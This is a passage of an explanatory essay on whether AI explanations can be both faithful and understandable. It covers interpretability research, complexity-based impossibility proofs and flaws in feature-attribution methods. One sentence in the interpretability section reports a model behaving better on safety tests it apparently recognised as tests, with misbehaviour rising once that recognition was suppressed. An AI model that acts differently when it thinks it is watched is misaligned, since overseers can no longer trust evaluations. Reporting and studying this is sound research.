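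But a higher-level account is exact only if the details it ignores never affect what it describes. Engineers design computer chips so that small variations in voltage don't turn a 0 into a 1, so programmers can ignore voltages. Nobody designs such a margin into a trained network. Thousands of contributions, each too small to mention, could together change a close decision, and an account that left them out would get that decision wrong. Ayonrinde and Jaburi quote Dmitry Vaintrob's remark that one can only ever interpret a neural network at a given scale of precision. They add that an explanation at maximal precision would include a lot of noise. If so, a completely faithful account would be a worse explanation for most purposes than a slightly inaccurate one.

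Ayonrinde and Jaburi also distinguish two kinds of faithfulness. Behavioural faithfulness is another name for fidelity, the match between the explanation's outputs and the model's. Explanatory faithfulness is how closely the explanation's intermediate results match the model's activations at each layer, over some set of inputs. The points sheet for the loan model is behaviourally faithful but not explanatorily faithful, since the model doesn't add up points.

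Explanatory faithfulness is much closer to what Jacovi and Goldberg wanted, but it doesn't guarantee that people can understand the explanation. A trace of every operation matches the activations at every layer perfectly, even though people can't read it. A readable account would also have to match the activations, but with far fewer and more meaningful terms.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that a network that copes well with inputs it has not seen before must have learned structure from its training data, and that an ideal explanation would describe its behaviour in terms of that structure. Their Principle of Explanatory Optimism is the further conjecture that people could understand such an explanation. The strong version is that people can understand everything important for the system's behaviour, given enough time, good explanations and memory aids. The weak version is that they can understand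 most of it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi think their field cannot succeed unless at least the weak version is true, but they offer no argument for either version.

Even the strong version would not be enough for complete faithfulness, because it covers only what is important. It could also be false, because a network might rely on what Ayonrinde and Jaburi call alien concepts, which no explanation could translate into human terms. The 2026 work on neurons is some evidence against this, since it found understandable descriptions for so many of them. Memorised exceptions could be a more ordinary obstacle. If a model uses 10,000 unrelated memorised facts in its answers, a complete global account has to list them all, however well people understand each one.

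### Whether one person has to hold it all

Programmers can understand a large operating system without knowing every line of its code. They divide the system into parts, describe each part by what it does for the others, and look inside a part only when they need to. A description of a neural network could also have several levels of detail. A 2023 essay in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread expresses the hope that larger structures will make it possible to understand models with enormous numbers of features. For instance, a group of features that detect the same curve at different angles needs only one description. The essay's examples come mostly from image models. Such structure is harder to find in language models because of superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by letting the features overlap.

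In December 2025 a commenter on a post about full understanding raised a strong objection to the idea that a person could look up only the part of a model relevant to each question, without knowing the whole model. To be sure of the answer, the person would still have to show that nothing elsewhere in the model invalidates it, and that requires knowing about the rest. Programmers can usually avoid this problem because they restrict how one part of a program may affect another, but training imposes few such restrictions on a network.

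The objection is mainly about certainty. A layered description might be correct, and a team might understand it between them, even if no one could prove that the parts add up to the whole. Perhaps a computer could check how the parts fit together. Its guarantee could be like the zero-knowledge proofs that Ayonrinde and Jaburi mention, which convince people that a statement is true without giving them any understanding of why. That would help show that an explanation is faithful, but people would still have to understand the explanation itself.

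Other models might help with the reading. Tigges and colleagues already used one model to test written descriptions of another model's neurons. If a model wrote 20 words about each of a million features, a person could read the result in about two months without sleep, or about six months of eight-hour days. That is far less than 14 years, but the descriptions would leave out how the features interact, which is most of what an account of the algorithm should explain. The reader would also have to trust the model that wrote them. According to *the pragmatic interpretability trap* (2026), a model that puts another model's activations into words can hallucinate the thinking it is supposed to report. Automated descriptions therefore need the same tests of faithfulness as any others.

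Researchers disagree about whether simplification is a fault in an explanation. Scientists often simplify, and Sarkar notes that astronomers accurately predicted the movements of the planets for centuries with a theory that put the earth at the centre. The philosopher Will Fleisher, in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI* (2022), argues that explanations of AI are like idealised scientific models, which misrepresent their subject but can still give people a genuine understanding of it. Others are stricter. Rudin would call such explanations "summaries of predictions", and Ayonrinde and Jaburi require mechanistic explanations to refer to things that really exist in the model.

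Fleisher's argument defends imperfect explanations well, but it doesn't show that perfect ones are possible. The comparison with science is also weak in one respect, because users of a simplified explanation of a neural network seldom know where it fails (Jacovi and Goldberg's fourth premise). Physicists, by contrast, know roughly when Newton's laws stop being accurate, so they can use them safely everywhere else.

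### The dispute over full reverse engineering

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out a network's algorithms from its weights and activations. Many hoped to reverse-engineer whole models this way, and by late 2025 they openly disagreed about whether to keep trying.

Leo Gao of OpenAI defended the goal, as a personal opinion, in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). His main evidence was that circuits had become much simpler. A well-known circuit from 2022, for one simple behaviour of a language model, involved over two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each, or more than 1,500 channels. The researchers who found it did not try to explain the model's MLPs, the other main kind of layer. Gao's team could now explain behaviours of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons, by training new models to be easier to interpret. Gao acknowledges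 that this makes the comparison not quite fair. He also reports that every existing method still scores zero on the strictest measures of understanding that researchers have devised. He grants that fully understanding neural networks may be impossible. His next target is an interpretable version of GPT-1, a language model from 2018.

Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind had given up complete reverse engineering as its aim. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes even a nearly complete version as "far out of reach" and gives several reasons:

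- Superposition makes features hard to separate, especially when they are spread over several layers.
- Models increasingly work through many steps and use outside tools, which makes their algorithms much more complicated.
- The leading method for separating features leaves a significant error that shows no sign of going away.
- Networks repair themselves. When researchers disable one part, other parts compensate, so the experiment doesn't show clearly what the first part did.
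- Models designed to be interpretable show no sign of becoming cheap enough to compete with the most capable ones.

The team also argues that partial understanding is often enough. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved in 0% of certain safety tests, apparently because it recognised them as tests. Researchers suppressed this recognition by adjusting the model's activations, and the rate rose to about 8%, though they had only a very incomplete idea of what was happening inside the model. In a 2025 interview with Wiblin, Nanda described a more modest hope of detecting 90% of the concepts a model is using 90% of the time. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* objects that this approach rewards whatever beats simpler methods on a task, whether or not it helps anyone understand the model better.

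A few people are much more confident, including Eric Ho, whose company Goodfire builds interpretability tools. He predicted in Sequoia Capital's *Mapping the Mind of a Neural Net* that researchers will fully decode neural networks by 2028. He has a commercial interest in the answer, and neither Gao nor the DeepMind team goes nearly as far. The DeepMind team does not rule out full reverse engineering with enough time and investment. The obstacles it describes are mostly faults in current methods and costs that might fall, so they are good reasons to expect slow progress but don't show that a complete, readable description is impossible.

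## Proofs that short explanations cannot be exact

A mathematical limit, unlike the obstacles that the Google DeepMind team listed, would not disappear with better methods or more money. Two recent papers set out to prove that such a limit exists. Both measure explanations against the shortest computer program that does the same job.

### The shortest program

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that prints it. Suppose a lender records 1,000 decisions as a string of letters, A for approve and R for refuse. If the decisions alternate, the program "print AR 500 times" reproduces them all. If the lender tossed a coin each time, almost certainly no program is much shorter than one that contains the whole list. Changing the programming language changes the complexity by at most a constant, because any program can run in another language if a translator is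 included, and the translator is the same length for every string.

A function f also has a Kolmogorov complexity, K(f), which is the length of the shortest program that computes the right output for every input. A loan rule with ten yes-or-no conditions amounts to a table of 1,024 decisions, or 1,024 bits. There are 2^1024 such tables but fewer than 2^1004 programs shorter than 1,004 bits. So fewer than one rule in a million has a program more than 20 bits shorter than its table.

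No program can compute Kolmogorov complexity for every string. If one could, a short program could use it to find and print the first string with a complexity above a billion bits, which would contradict that string's complexity. An upper limit is easy to get, because a compressed file and the program that unpacks it together print the original string, but lower limits are much harder to prove. Gregory Chaitin showed that for any consistent set of axioms there is a threshold, and nobody can use those axioms to prove that a particular string's complexity exceeds it. The threshold is roughly the length of a program that lists everything provable from the axioms, perhaps a few pages of code. The same reasoning applies to functions. Counting shows that nearly all large tables are complex, but nobody can prove that a particular large network takes more than those few pages to describe exactly.

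### Rao's complexity gap

In *The Limits of AI Explainability*, Rao (2025) treats a model as a function f from inputs to outputs. An explanation is a second function g that approximates f and is simple enough for people to understand, meaning that K(g) is below some limit.

The central result is that an explanation with no error on any input needs at least K(f) bits, the length of the shortest program for f. If an explanation g gives the same output as f for every input, then f and g are the same function, so any program for g is also a program for f.

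This is correct, and it follows almost immediately from the definition of K(f). It improves on Jacovi and Goldberg's pigeonhole step, which shows only that some model or other must lack an exact explanation. Here the condition is specific: the models without a short exact explanation are exactly those with a large K(f). (Chaitin's result means that nobody can prove a given network is one of them.)

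Rao's functions specify only outputs, so strictly speaking the theorem is about fidelity. But a complete description of how a model works is enough to calculate its outputs, so it also needs at least K(f) bits. The theorem doesn't apply to true but partial explanations such as "a guarantor is enough for approval", which doesn't give an output for every input and has no error in Rao's sense.

Rao's claim that nothing simpler than the model itself can explain it perfectly is right only if "the model itself" means the shortest program that behaves like the model, which may be far shorter than the list of weights. Suppose a network with a billion weights learns chess purely by playing against itself, and all the random choices in its training come from a single starting number. The rules of chess, the training code and that number are enough to recreate every weight, so K(f), the length of the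 shortest program, is at most a few pages of code.

The chess example also shows that a short exact description can be useless as an explanation. Someone who had read the training code could reproduce the network's moves, given enough computing time, but would not know why it sacrificed a bishop.

### How large the error has to be

The complexity gap guarantees at least one wrong output, but an explanation that fails for one applicant in a billion may be good enough for any practical purpose. The amount of further error depends on the model.

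Thirty yes-or-no conditions define about 1.07 billion kinds of applicant. Suppose a model follows a one-line rule for all but 10,000 of these kinds, picked at random, and does the opposite for those. Listing the exceptions takes about 180,000 bits, so K(f) is almost certainly close to that. The one-line rule is thousands of times shorter than any exact explanation, yet it is wrong for fewer than one kind of applicant in 100,000.

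At the other extreme is a rule picked at random from all possible rules. The calculation in Rao's proof supports the claim that any explanation shorter than about 18% of the full table will almost certainly be wrong on at least a quarter of the inputs. Rao argues that this holds for any explanation even slightly shorter than the table, which is too strong. With ten conditions, an explanation could copy 768 of the 1,024 rows and guess "approve" for the other 256. About half of the guesses would be right, so the error would be about one eighth.

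The gap in length between a model and its explanation therefore doesn't determine the size of the error. *Rate Distortion and Denoising of Individual Data Using Kolmogorov complexity* similarly shows that, for single strings, the trade-off between the length of a description and its error can take a wide range of shapes.

Rao also claims, incorrectly, that an explanation shorter than K(f) must have some average error over the inputs the model receives in use. Suppose a lender's model approves everybody with a steady income and follows an arbitrary table for everybody else, and that only people with a steady income ever apply. The explanation "approve" is right for every applicant, so its average error is zero. But if the model uses thirty yes-or-no conditions, the table for people without a steady income could have over 500 million arbitrary entries, which would make K(f) far larger than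 the length of the explanation.

The proof fails where Rao replaces f with a simpler function that agrees with it on the inputs that occur. Rao argues that this function and a list of corrections would together describe f in fewer than K(f) bits, but the corrections are the 500 million entries, so the description need not be that short. The result about perfect explanations holds only when "perfect" means right on every possible input. Whether the unused inputs matter depends on what the explanation is supposed to cover, and they would matter a lot if the lender began to accept applications from people without a steady income.

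### Smooth models

Many models output a number that often changes only slightly when the input changes slightly. Rao estimates how long an approximate explanation of such a model needs to be. Rao assumes that each input is a number between 0 and 1 and that the output never changes by more than L times the distance the input moves. The explanation divides the range of each input into equal parts, which cuts the input space into cells, and records the model's output at the centre of each cell.

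If L = 1 and the allowed error is 0.1, five cells are enough for one input, because no point is more than 0.1 from the centre of its cell. With more inputs, the number of cells depends on how we measure distance. Rao uses the straight-line distance. Using the largest difference in any single input instead keeps the number at five parts per input.

| Number of inputs | Cells (largest single difference) | Cells (straight-line distance) |
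|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 25 | 64 |
| 3 | 125 | 729 |
| 10 | 9,765,625 | about 1.1 trillion |

In general, the number of bits is at most proportional to (L/δ)^d × log(L/δ), where δ is the allowed error and d is the number of inputs. With ten inputs, halving the allowed error multiplies the number of cells by about a thousand.

These figures show how many cells are sufficient, not how many are necessary. For example, a model that outputs the average of its ten inputs is smooth, and one line describes it exactly. Rao claims a matching lower limit on the error for every smooth function, but a model that always outputs 0.5 is a counterexample, because a few characters describe it exactly. The proof mistakenly treats L, an upper limit on how much the output can vary, as a lower limit.

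Some smooth models do need that many bits, though. One kind has the same ten inputs and outputs 0.5 on the edge of every cell. Inside each cell, the output either rises to 0.6 at the centre or falls to 0.4, independently of the other cells. The slope is never more than 1 if distance is measured by the largest difference in any single input. An explanation with an error below 0.1 has to get the direction right in every cell, which makes 9,765,625 independent yes-or-no facts. By the same counting as before, nearly all models of this kind need nearly 9.8 million bits. Even approximate explanations can therefore have to be long, but nobody has shown that trained networks are this irregular.

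Rao gives two reasons why real cases may be easier. One is that real data usually occupy only a small part of the space of possible inputs. If a model takes 1,000 measurements but the data lie close to a ten-dimensional surface, the exponent is about 10 instead of 1,000. This smaller exponent applies to the average error on such data, so the explanation could still be badly wrong on other inputs. Even ten dimensions can mean millions of cells.

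The other reason is that a local explanation has much less to cover. Within 0.1 of one applicant, the output of a model with L = 1 differs by at most 0.1 from its output for that applicant, so a single number is enough. Rao argues that the explanation's length also grows very slowly for larger neighbourhoods. However, that proof leaves out the bits needed to record the outputs in different parts of the neighbourhood, and counting them makes the growth exponential again.

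### A theorem about regulation

Rao uses these results to derive a theorem that no regulatory framework can simultaneously pursue unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations that people can interpret, and negligible explanation error. Regulators would have to restrict models to those simple enough to explain, accept some error, or accept that people will not understand the explanations.

The argument takes "unrestricted capabilities" to mean that K(f) has no upper limit. Once K(f) is above what people can understand, any understandable explanation has some error. Rao then says that this error is no longer negligible for sufficiently complex models. That does not follow, because the proof's lower limit on the error is the smallest possible difference between two distinct outputs, which doesn't depend on the model's complexity. The limit is one whole decision for yes-or-no decisions and zero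 for outputs that vary continuously. The model with 10,000 exceptions also shows that the share of wrong outputs can stay tiny.

A weaker version of the theorem still holds. If a law required an understandable explanation that was right on every possible input, no explanation of some models could meet the requirement. It is less clear whether these would include the most capable models, because a capable model can have low Kolmogorov complexity. The chess network could beat every human and still have a K(f) of a few pages.

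It is also doubtful that many laws make such a demand. Rao's main example is Article 13 of the European Union's AI Act, which requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for users to interpret their output. An explanation with occasional errors could meet that standard. Rao advises regulators to state how much error they will accept for each purpose, which is sensible even without the theorem.

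### Four conditions that cannot all hold

Suzuki and Wang published a more ambitious theorem in May 2026. It brings in the difficulty of the task and the quality of the AI, and they conclude from it that four conditions cannot all hold together:

- The environment is complex, which means that no short program can produce the right outputs from the inputs.
- The AI performs well.
- People can understand the explanation.
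- The explanation is completely faithful.

They recommend giving up the fourth, because the first three are usually unavoidable or too valuable to lose. They want AI governance to assume that explanations will never be completely faithful.

Their AI may be random, as language models usually are. For an input x, it gives each possible output y a probability Q(y|x). A text counts as a completely faithful explanation if a fixed program, the interpreter, can calculate these probabilities from the text to any desired precision. The interpreter has to be the same for all models, because otherwise someone could number all possible models and offer "model 17" as an explanation.

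They do not try to define what people can understand. They assume only that people cannot understand an explanation that is too long, so it is enough to prove that the explanation must be long. With the notation slightly simplified and all lengths in bits, the inequality is:

−log₂ Q(y|x) + B·|e| + 2 log₂(B·|e| + 1) ≥ C(y|x) + c

The first term is the surprisal of the output y under the AI's predictions. It is 0 if the AI gave y a probability of 1, 1 for a probability of one half, and 3 for one eighth. When y is the right answer, low surprisal means good performance. The explanation e of the AI's behaviour on the input x has |e| characters of at most B bits each (7 for plain English text), so its length is at most B·|e| bits. The logarithm after it is a small correction. On the right, C(y|x) is the length of the shortest program that prints y when given x. The constant c is negative and does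 not depend on the AI, the input or the output.

So if the right output has no short program and its surprise to the AI is low, the explanation must be long. Suzuki and Wang also average the inequality over all inputs and outputs in the environment and get the same trade-off between average surprise, length and complexity.

The proof turns the explanation into a program that prints y:

1. The interpreter reads the explanation and calculates the probability of every possible output.
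2. It lays the outputs side by side on a line from 0 to 1, each with a segment as long as its probability.
3. A binary fraction then points to the segment for y. A segment of length one eighth needs about 3 bits, and in general the pointer needs −log₂ Q(y|x) bits plus at most 4.
4. The explanation, the pointer and a fixed decoding program together print y from x. C(y|x) is the length of the shortest program that does this, so it cannot be greater than their total length.

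The logarithmic correction accounts for the extra length needed to mark where the explanation ends and the pointer begins. The proof seems sound, and it covers anything from which the probabilities can be calculated, unlike the arguments about particular explanation methods. It is less clear that the theorem supports the advice to give up complete faithfulness.

Suzuki and Wang explain why they measure complexity through individual outputs instead of using the more obvious measure, the length of the shortest program for the environment's own probabilities, P. They prove that P can be arbitrarily complex even when an AI with a short exact explanation performs almost perfectly. In their example, P differs from a simple distribution only in the probabilities of two outputs, one of which has no short description. Any program for P has to encode that output, but an AI that ignores the difference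 loses almost no accuracy.

### One decision and one long answer

A program can print any output by containing it in full, so C(y|x) is at most about the length of the output. The inequality therefore never requires the explanation of a single output to be much longer than the output itself.

For a yes-or-no decision, C(y|x) is at most one bit plus a constant, so it sets no effective limit on how short the explanation can be. The single word "approve" is a completely faithful explanation of a loan approval under Suzuki and Wang's definition, even though it gives no reason for the approval. If the model always approves this applicant, the word is enough to calculate the probability of each possible decision.

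Now suppose a language model writes a 500-word answer. With spaces, that is about 3,000 characters, or 21,000 bits at 7 bits each. A good language model's surprise at the answer would be about one bit per character, or 3,000 bits. Even if no program shorter than 21,000 bits could print the answer, the inequality would only require the explanation to be at least 18,000 bits long, or about 430 words. That is slightly shorter than the answer itself, so an explanation of that length would not be too long to read.

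In many cases, even less is left for the explanation to cover on average. *Lecture notes on descriptional complexity and randomness* (2021) includes a standard theorem that, for a computable distribution P, the average length of the shortest program for an output lies, up to a constant, between the entropy of P (the lowest average surprise that any predictor can achieve) and that entropy plus the complexity of P itself. If P is simple, a near-perfect AI's average surprise accounts for almost all of the outputs' average complexity, so the explanation can be short.

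Suzuki and Wang anticipate this objection. They describe an environment with one question and one right answer, a long string that no short program can produce. An AI that always gives this answer has no surprise, so its explanation must carry the full complexity of the string. Grünwald and Vitányi (2008), in *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity*, make the same point with two messages, whose entropy is at most one bit even though each message can be arbitrarily complex. These examples prove that the inequality is not empty, but the explanation in Suzuki and Wang's example is again only a copy of the answer.

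The constant c weakens the limit further, because it includes about three times the length of the interpreter. If explanations are in ordinary English, the interpreter has to calculate exact probabilities from English text. The only programs that handle English well today are language models with billions of weights. With such an interpreter, c would be much larger than the complexity of any single answer. A formal language would need a much smaller interpreter, but fewer people could read the explanation.

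These results concern outputs, but a faithful explanation should describe the process. Suzuki and Wang note that their theorem still holds if the output includes the network's internal numbers. An explanation would then have to reproduce every number the network computed on the way, so "Approve" would no longer be enough. It might need to be very long, because those numbers depend on the weights. But this limit applies only to accounts at what Marr called the implementation level. A correct account of the algorithm that did not mention individual numbers would fall outside the definition, so the theorem could not rule it out.

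### Many questions at once

Suzuki and Wang observe only that a global explanation must be at least as long as the explanation for any single input, up to a constant. For a yes-or-no model, this minimum length is still about one bit, though one would expect a stricter limit for a global explanation.

Treating a long list of questions as one input and the list of answers as one output gives a stronger limit. The AI answers each question separately, so the surprise it assigns to the whole list is the sum of the surprises it assigns to the individual answers. A global explanation gives the probabilities for every question, and a slightly modified interpreter can multiply them to get the probability of the whole list, so the theorem applies to the list. Its right-hand side can now be as large as the whole list of answers, while the constant appears only once.

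Suppose an AI has learned whether each of a million people was born on an odd or even day of the month, and nothing else about these people predicts it. The list of right answers then has a complexity of about a million bits. The next table shows the minimum length of a completely faithful global explanation, leaving out the constant and the small correction and assuming 7 bits per character and six characters per word.

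| Probability the AI gives each right answer | Total surprise (bits) | Minimum length (bits) | Minimum length (words) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1,000,000 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 152,000 | 848,000 | 20,200 |
| 0.99 | 14,500 | 985,500 | 23,500 |
| 1 | 0 | 1,000,000 | 23,800 |

"It guesses" is a complete explanation of an AI that guesses, but an explanation of an AI that knows the answers must contain them. With a billion people, the last row would be 23.8 million words, or more than 280 ordinary books. This limits global explanations and brings Suzuki and Wang's theorem close to Rao's. Under both theorems, an explanation must be roughly as long as the shortest program that gives all the answers when the AI is certain and the list includes every possible question.

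In this example, even an approximate explanation has to be long. Suzuki and Wang leave inexact explanations to future work, but a counting argument covers this case. An explanation of 500,000 bits, half of what an exact one needs, must be wrong about at least 110,000 of the million people. If it made fewer errors, the corrections would fit in less than the other 500,000 bits, and adding them would give an exact explanation shorter than the minimum. A million unrelated facts therefore have no equivalent of the one-line loan rule, which was almost always right.

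For questions whose answers follow from a rule, the limit almost disappears. A few lines of code can answer a million multiplication problems, so an AI that multiplies perfectly could have a very short exact explanation. Large language models have learned both rules and unrelated facts. The minimum length that the theorem sets for explaining them exactly comes mainly from the facts, which are probably the easiest part of the model to understand.

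The assumption that people can't understand a long explanation is doubtful. Suzuki and Wang consider the objection that a long text can be easy if it is regular, such as "01" repeated a million times, and reply that a regular text always has a short equivalent. But irregular long texts can be easy too. A telephone directory has no short equivalent and nobody could memorise it, yet anyone can use it and understand every entry. If an explanation consisted of a short account of the rules and a directory of the facts the model had memorised, people could reasonably say that they understood the model. The explanation would fail Suzuki and Wang's condition only if one person had to take in the whole text.

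It is also uncertain whether the tasks of real AI systems are complex in the required sense. Suzuki and Wang concede that their measure has "little hope of being computable in practice". They hypothesize that no short program will ever do what large models do, and point out that programs wrote poor text until large language models arrived. This history is some evidence for the hypothesis, but it shows only that nobody found a short program. A program that trains a large model could also be fairly short if it didn't have to include the training data.

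Kolmogorov complexity also ignores running time, which Suzuki and Wang list as a limitation. A program counts as short even if it would run for a million years. People need explanations they can apply in minutes or hours, so a limit that accounted for running time could be stricter than either theorem. It might rule out a description like the chess network's training code, which is exact and short but takes an enormous amount of computation to produce a single move.

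## Proofs about feature scores and local approximations

Proofs based on program length do little to limit explanations that cover a single decision or make only a partial claim. Feature attributions and simple approximations of a model near one input usually do both, and their limits come from their form instead. For example, three feature scores cannot show that either of two reasons would have been enough for the decision, however precise the scores are.

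### Shapley values on the loan rule

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a team's winnings among its members. SHAP, one of the most popular attribution methods, applies it to a model's features. In the earlier example, the applicant has a steady income, no past default and a guarantor. We count an approval as 1 and a refusal as 0, start with all three features set to 0, and add them one at a time. The feature that turns the refusal into an approval gets the credit.

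| Order in which the features are added | Feature that brings approval |
|---|---|
| income, no default, guarantor | no default |
| income, guarantor, no default | guarantor |
| no default, income, guarantor | income |
| no default, guarantor, income | guarantor |
| guarantor, income, no default | guarantor |
| guarantor, no default, income | guarantor |

A feature's Shapley value is its average credit over the six orders, so the guarantor gets 2/3 and the other two get 1/6 each. Deleting one feature at a time, as in the erasure tests, gives all three features a score of zero instead.

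Most readers of the Shapley values would presumably take the guarantor as the reason, and some would wrongly conclude that the applicant needed one, when income and a clean record were enough. The three zeros are just as misleading. Both sets of numbers are correct by their own definitions, but neither measures quite what a reader wants to know.

A different lender could use the rule "approve if guarantor AND (steady income OR no past default)". This applicant's Shapley values would still be 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6, but this lender would reject the applicant without the guarantor. So nobody can tell from the scores whether the guarantor was essential.

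Shapley values also depend only on outputs, so the guarantor's value is 2/3 even in the version of the loan program that stops before reading this applicant's guarantor.

The scores change again if we start from a different applicant:

| Starting point | Income | No default | Guarantor |
|---|---|---|---|
| None of the three features | 1/6 | 1/6 | 2/3 |
| Steady income only | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Guarantor only | 0 | 0 | 0 |
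| Average over all eight kinds of applicant | 1/12 | 1/12 | 5/24 |

The starting point is called the baseline. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) argue that attributions are meaningful only relative to assumptions such as the choice of baseline, and they propose a ten-item checklist for reporting them.

Averaging over other applicants can even give credit to a feature that played no part in the decision. *Regional Explanations* (Amoukou and Brunel, 2025) proves this for exact Shapley values with independent features, so the cause is neither sampling error nor correlation. Its example is a model that uses one formula for some inputs and another for the rest. A lender could similarly judge existing customers only on income and new customers only on past defaults. Suppose an existing customer has a steady income and no past default, and the baseline is an average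 over applicants in which each of these three features is independently present half the time. Income then gets a Shapley value of 3/8 and the clean record gets 1/8, although the lender ignores the records of existing customers. Being an existing customer gets 0, although it determined which rule applied.

### Same score, opposite behaviour

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, later published in the journal PNAS, turned this kind of failure into a general theorem. It covers attribution methods with two properties:

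- A method is complete if the scores always add up to the model's output for the input minus its average output over the baseline.
- A method is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions of single features, each feature gets the score it would get if its own function were the whole model.

SHAP has both properties, and Integrated Gradients has them under mild conditions. Integrated Gradients adds up the model's gradients along a straight path from the baseline to the input.

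The loan scores are "complete" in this sense because 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6 add up to 1. This holds even for the program that never used the guarantor input, so completeness in this sense has almost nothing to do with complete faithfulness.

The theorem concerns using the scores to choose between two hypotheses about the model near an input, for instance that a higher income would raise the output or that it would lower it. A method of choosing is judged by adding its worst-case probabilities of being right under each hypothesis. Tossing a coin is right half the time under both, for a total of 1. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that no method that uses complete and linear scores can guarantee a higher total if the model could be any of a fairly rich class of functions. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this condition.

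The proof constructs two models that behave differently near the input but get the same score. Here is a simple case, with income in thousands as the only feature and straight lines between the listed points:

| Income | 0 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output of model A | 0 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Output of model B | 0 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0 |

Let the baseline be all incomes from 0 to 100, equally weighted. Both models have an average output of 0.3, so any complete method gives an applicant who earns 50 a score of 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2. A small raise would help this applicant under model A and hurt them under model B. The score can also change when the model's outputs near the applicant stay the same. If model A's output were 1 at both ends instead of 0, its average would be 0.7 and the score would be −0.2.

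With more features, the proof adds up one such function per feature, and linearity ensures that each feature keeps its score. Adjusting the far ends of the functions can always produce any desired score, so the construction works for nearly any input and any pair of behaviours.

People do draw conclusions that the theorem shows to be unsafe. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials in which researchers took near-zero Shapley values to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on the outcome measure.

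This is a worst-case result, so the scores might work better on trained networks than on models A and B. To test this, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets, five of tables and three of images. They varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and checked whether the scores predicted which direction would raise the output and whether the output was unusually sensitive to that feature. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every case. Simpler methods that use only the model's behavior near the input did much better on some of the tables, but no method did much better than guessing on images.

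The experiments suggest that the theorem matters beyond contrived functions. Switching to another method with similar properties may not help much, since *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) argues that the usual axioms tend to force similar attributions.

The statement "This feature's Shapley value is 0.2" is true of both models, but the theorem shows that it guarantees nothing about what would happen if the feature changed a little, which is what many people want to know. This supports Shanklin and colleagues' complaint that attribution scores do not amount to a definite claim.

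### A straight line cannot follow a bend

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, show that eight popular explanation methods, including versions of SHAP and Integrated Gradients, all fit a linear model to the original model over some neighbourhood of the input. The methods differ in how they choose the neighbourhood and measure the error, which helps explain why they often disagree about the same prediction.

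Han and colleagues then prove what they call a no-free-lunch theorem. Suppose an explanation from some class, such as straight lines, fits the model well in one neighbourhood. In some other neighbourhood, its largest error must be at least d, the smallest maximum error that any explanation in the class could achieve over all inputs. If the class cannot approximate the model arbitrarily closely, d is above zero.

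The function f(x) = |x|, which removes the minus sign from negative numbers, is a simple example. Near x = 1, the line g(x) = x matches it perfectly. At x = −1, the slope of f is −1 but the slope of g is 1, so the explanation's slope is off by 2. Its output is also off by 2, since it gives −1 instead of 1. No other line fits everywhere either. Between −1 and 1, the best line is flat at 0.5, and it is off by 0.5 at both ends and in the middle. So d is 0.5, and the theorem guarantees an error of at least 0.5 for every line, while the error of g at x = −1 is four times that.

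The short proof uses a neighbourhood that stretches from the original input to the one where the explanation does worst. That neighbourhood may cross the whole input space, so the theorem doesn't show that a local explanation is wrong near the original input. The statement "For positive x, the output rises exactly as fast as x" is true without exception, so the error comes from using the slope without stating where it applies. Bilodeau and colleagues' result is more damaging in this respect, because the scores fail to describe the model's behaviour around the input they are meant to explain.

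The limit also does not apply if the explanation can take a form that suits the model. For example, "drop the minus sign" describes |x| exactly and is hardly longer than the equation of a line.

Even when the model is linear and d is zero, a reader has to know what the scores represent. For the model f(x) = 3x at x = 2, the gradient is 3, while Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero gives 6, the weight times the input. Han and colleagues found the same difference in a linear model of life expectancy. The plain gradient and a smoothed version of it recovered the model's weights, but SHAP, Integrated Gradients and three other methods returned the weights multiplied by the inputs.

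### How much a local explanation rules out

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), a group in Tübingen, tried to prove in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* that the problem goes beyond any particular method. They imagine someone who knows what class of functions the model belongs to and has seen its output for one input. The explanation then rules out some of the functions that were still possible. They call the explanation informative if the remaining functions, as a group, are less able to fit random labels, a standard measure of how flexible a class of functions is.

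By this standard, gradients are uninformative if the model could be any differentiable function, and SHAP is uninformative if the model could be a decision tree of any depth. Shapley values for an input depend only on the average output and on the outputs for inputs that share at least one feature value with it. A deep enough tree can keep these fixed and still give almost any output for other inputs. Both methods become informative for simpler classes, such as trees of limited depth or functions whose gradients are bounded and change slowly.

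The loan rule belongs to a very simple class, the 256 possible rules for three yes-or-no conditions. Of these, 128 approve the applicant in our example, and only six of those also give the Shapley values 1/6, 1/6 and 2/3, so the scores are highly informative. But under five of the six rules, the lender would refuse this applicant without the guarantor, while under the true rule the lender would still approve. Someone who used the scores sensibly would therefore probably conclude, wrongly, that the applicant needed the guarantor.

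An explanation can also be faithful without being informative, like Günther and colleagues' example of an "explanation" that just repeats the output. So their theorems allow completely faithful local explanations of complex models, but show that people may learn very little from such an explanation about how the model treats anyone else.

The paper's title is stronger than its results, because it also identifies explanations that are informative for very complex functions:

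- A perfect anchor is a condition that guarantees the decision. "Every applicant with a guarantor is approved" is one for the loan rule.
- A strong counterfactual is the nearest input with a different decision, which guarantees that every closer input gets the same decision.
- A locally stable explanation comes with a region and a limit on how much the explanation changes within it.

All of these make a claim about a whole region instead of a single point, and verifying that claim is usually the hard part. Verifying the anchor above takes four checks, but for a large network, an anchor found by sampling might have exceptions that the sample missed, and an anchor with exceptions is again uninformative for trees of unlimited depth. Similarly, practical counterfactual methods find a nearby input with a different decision but do not guarantee that it is the nearest.

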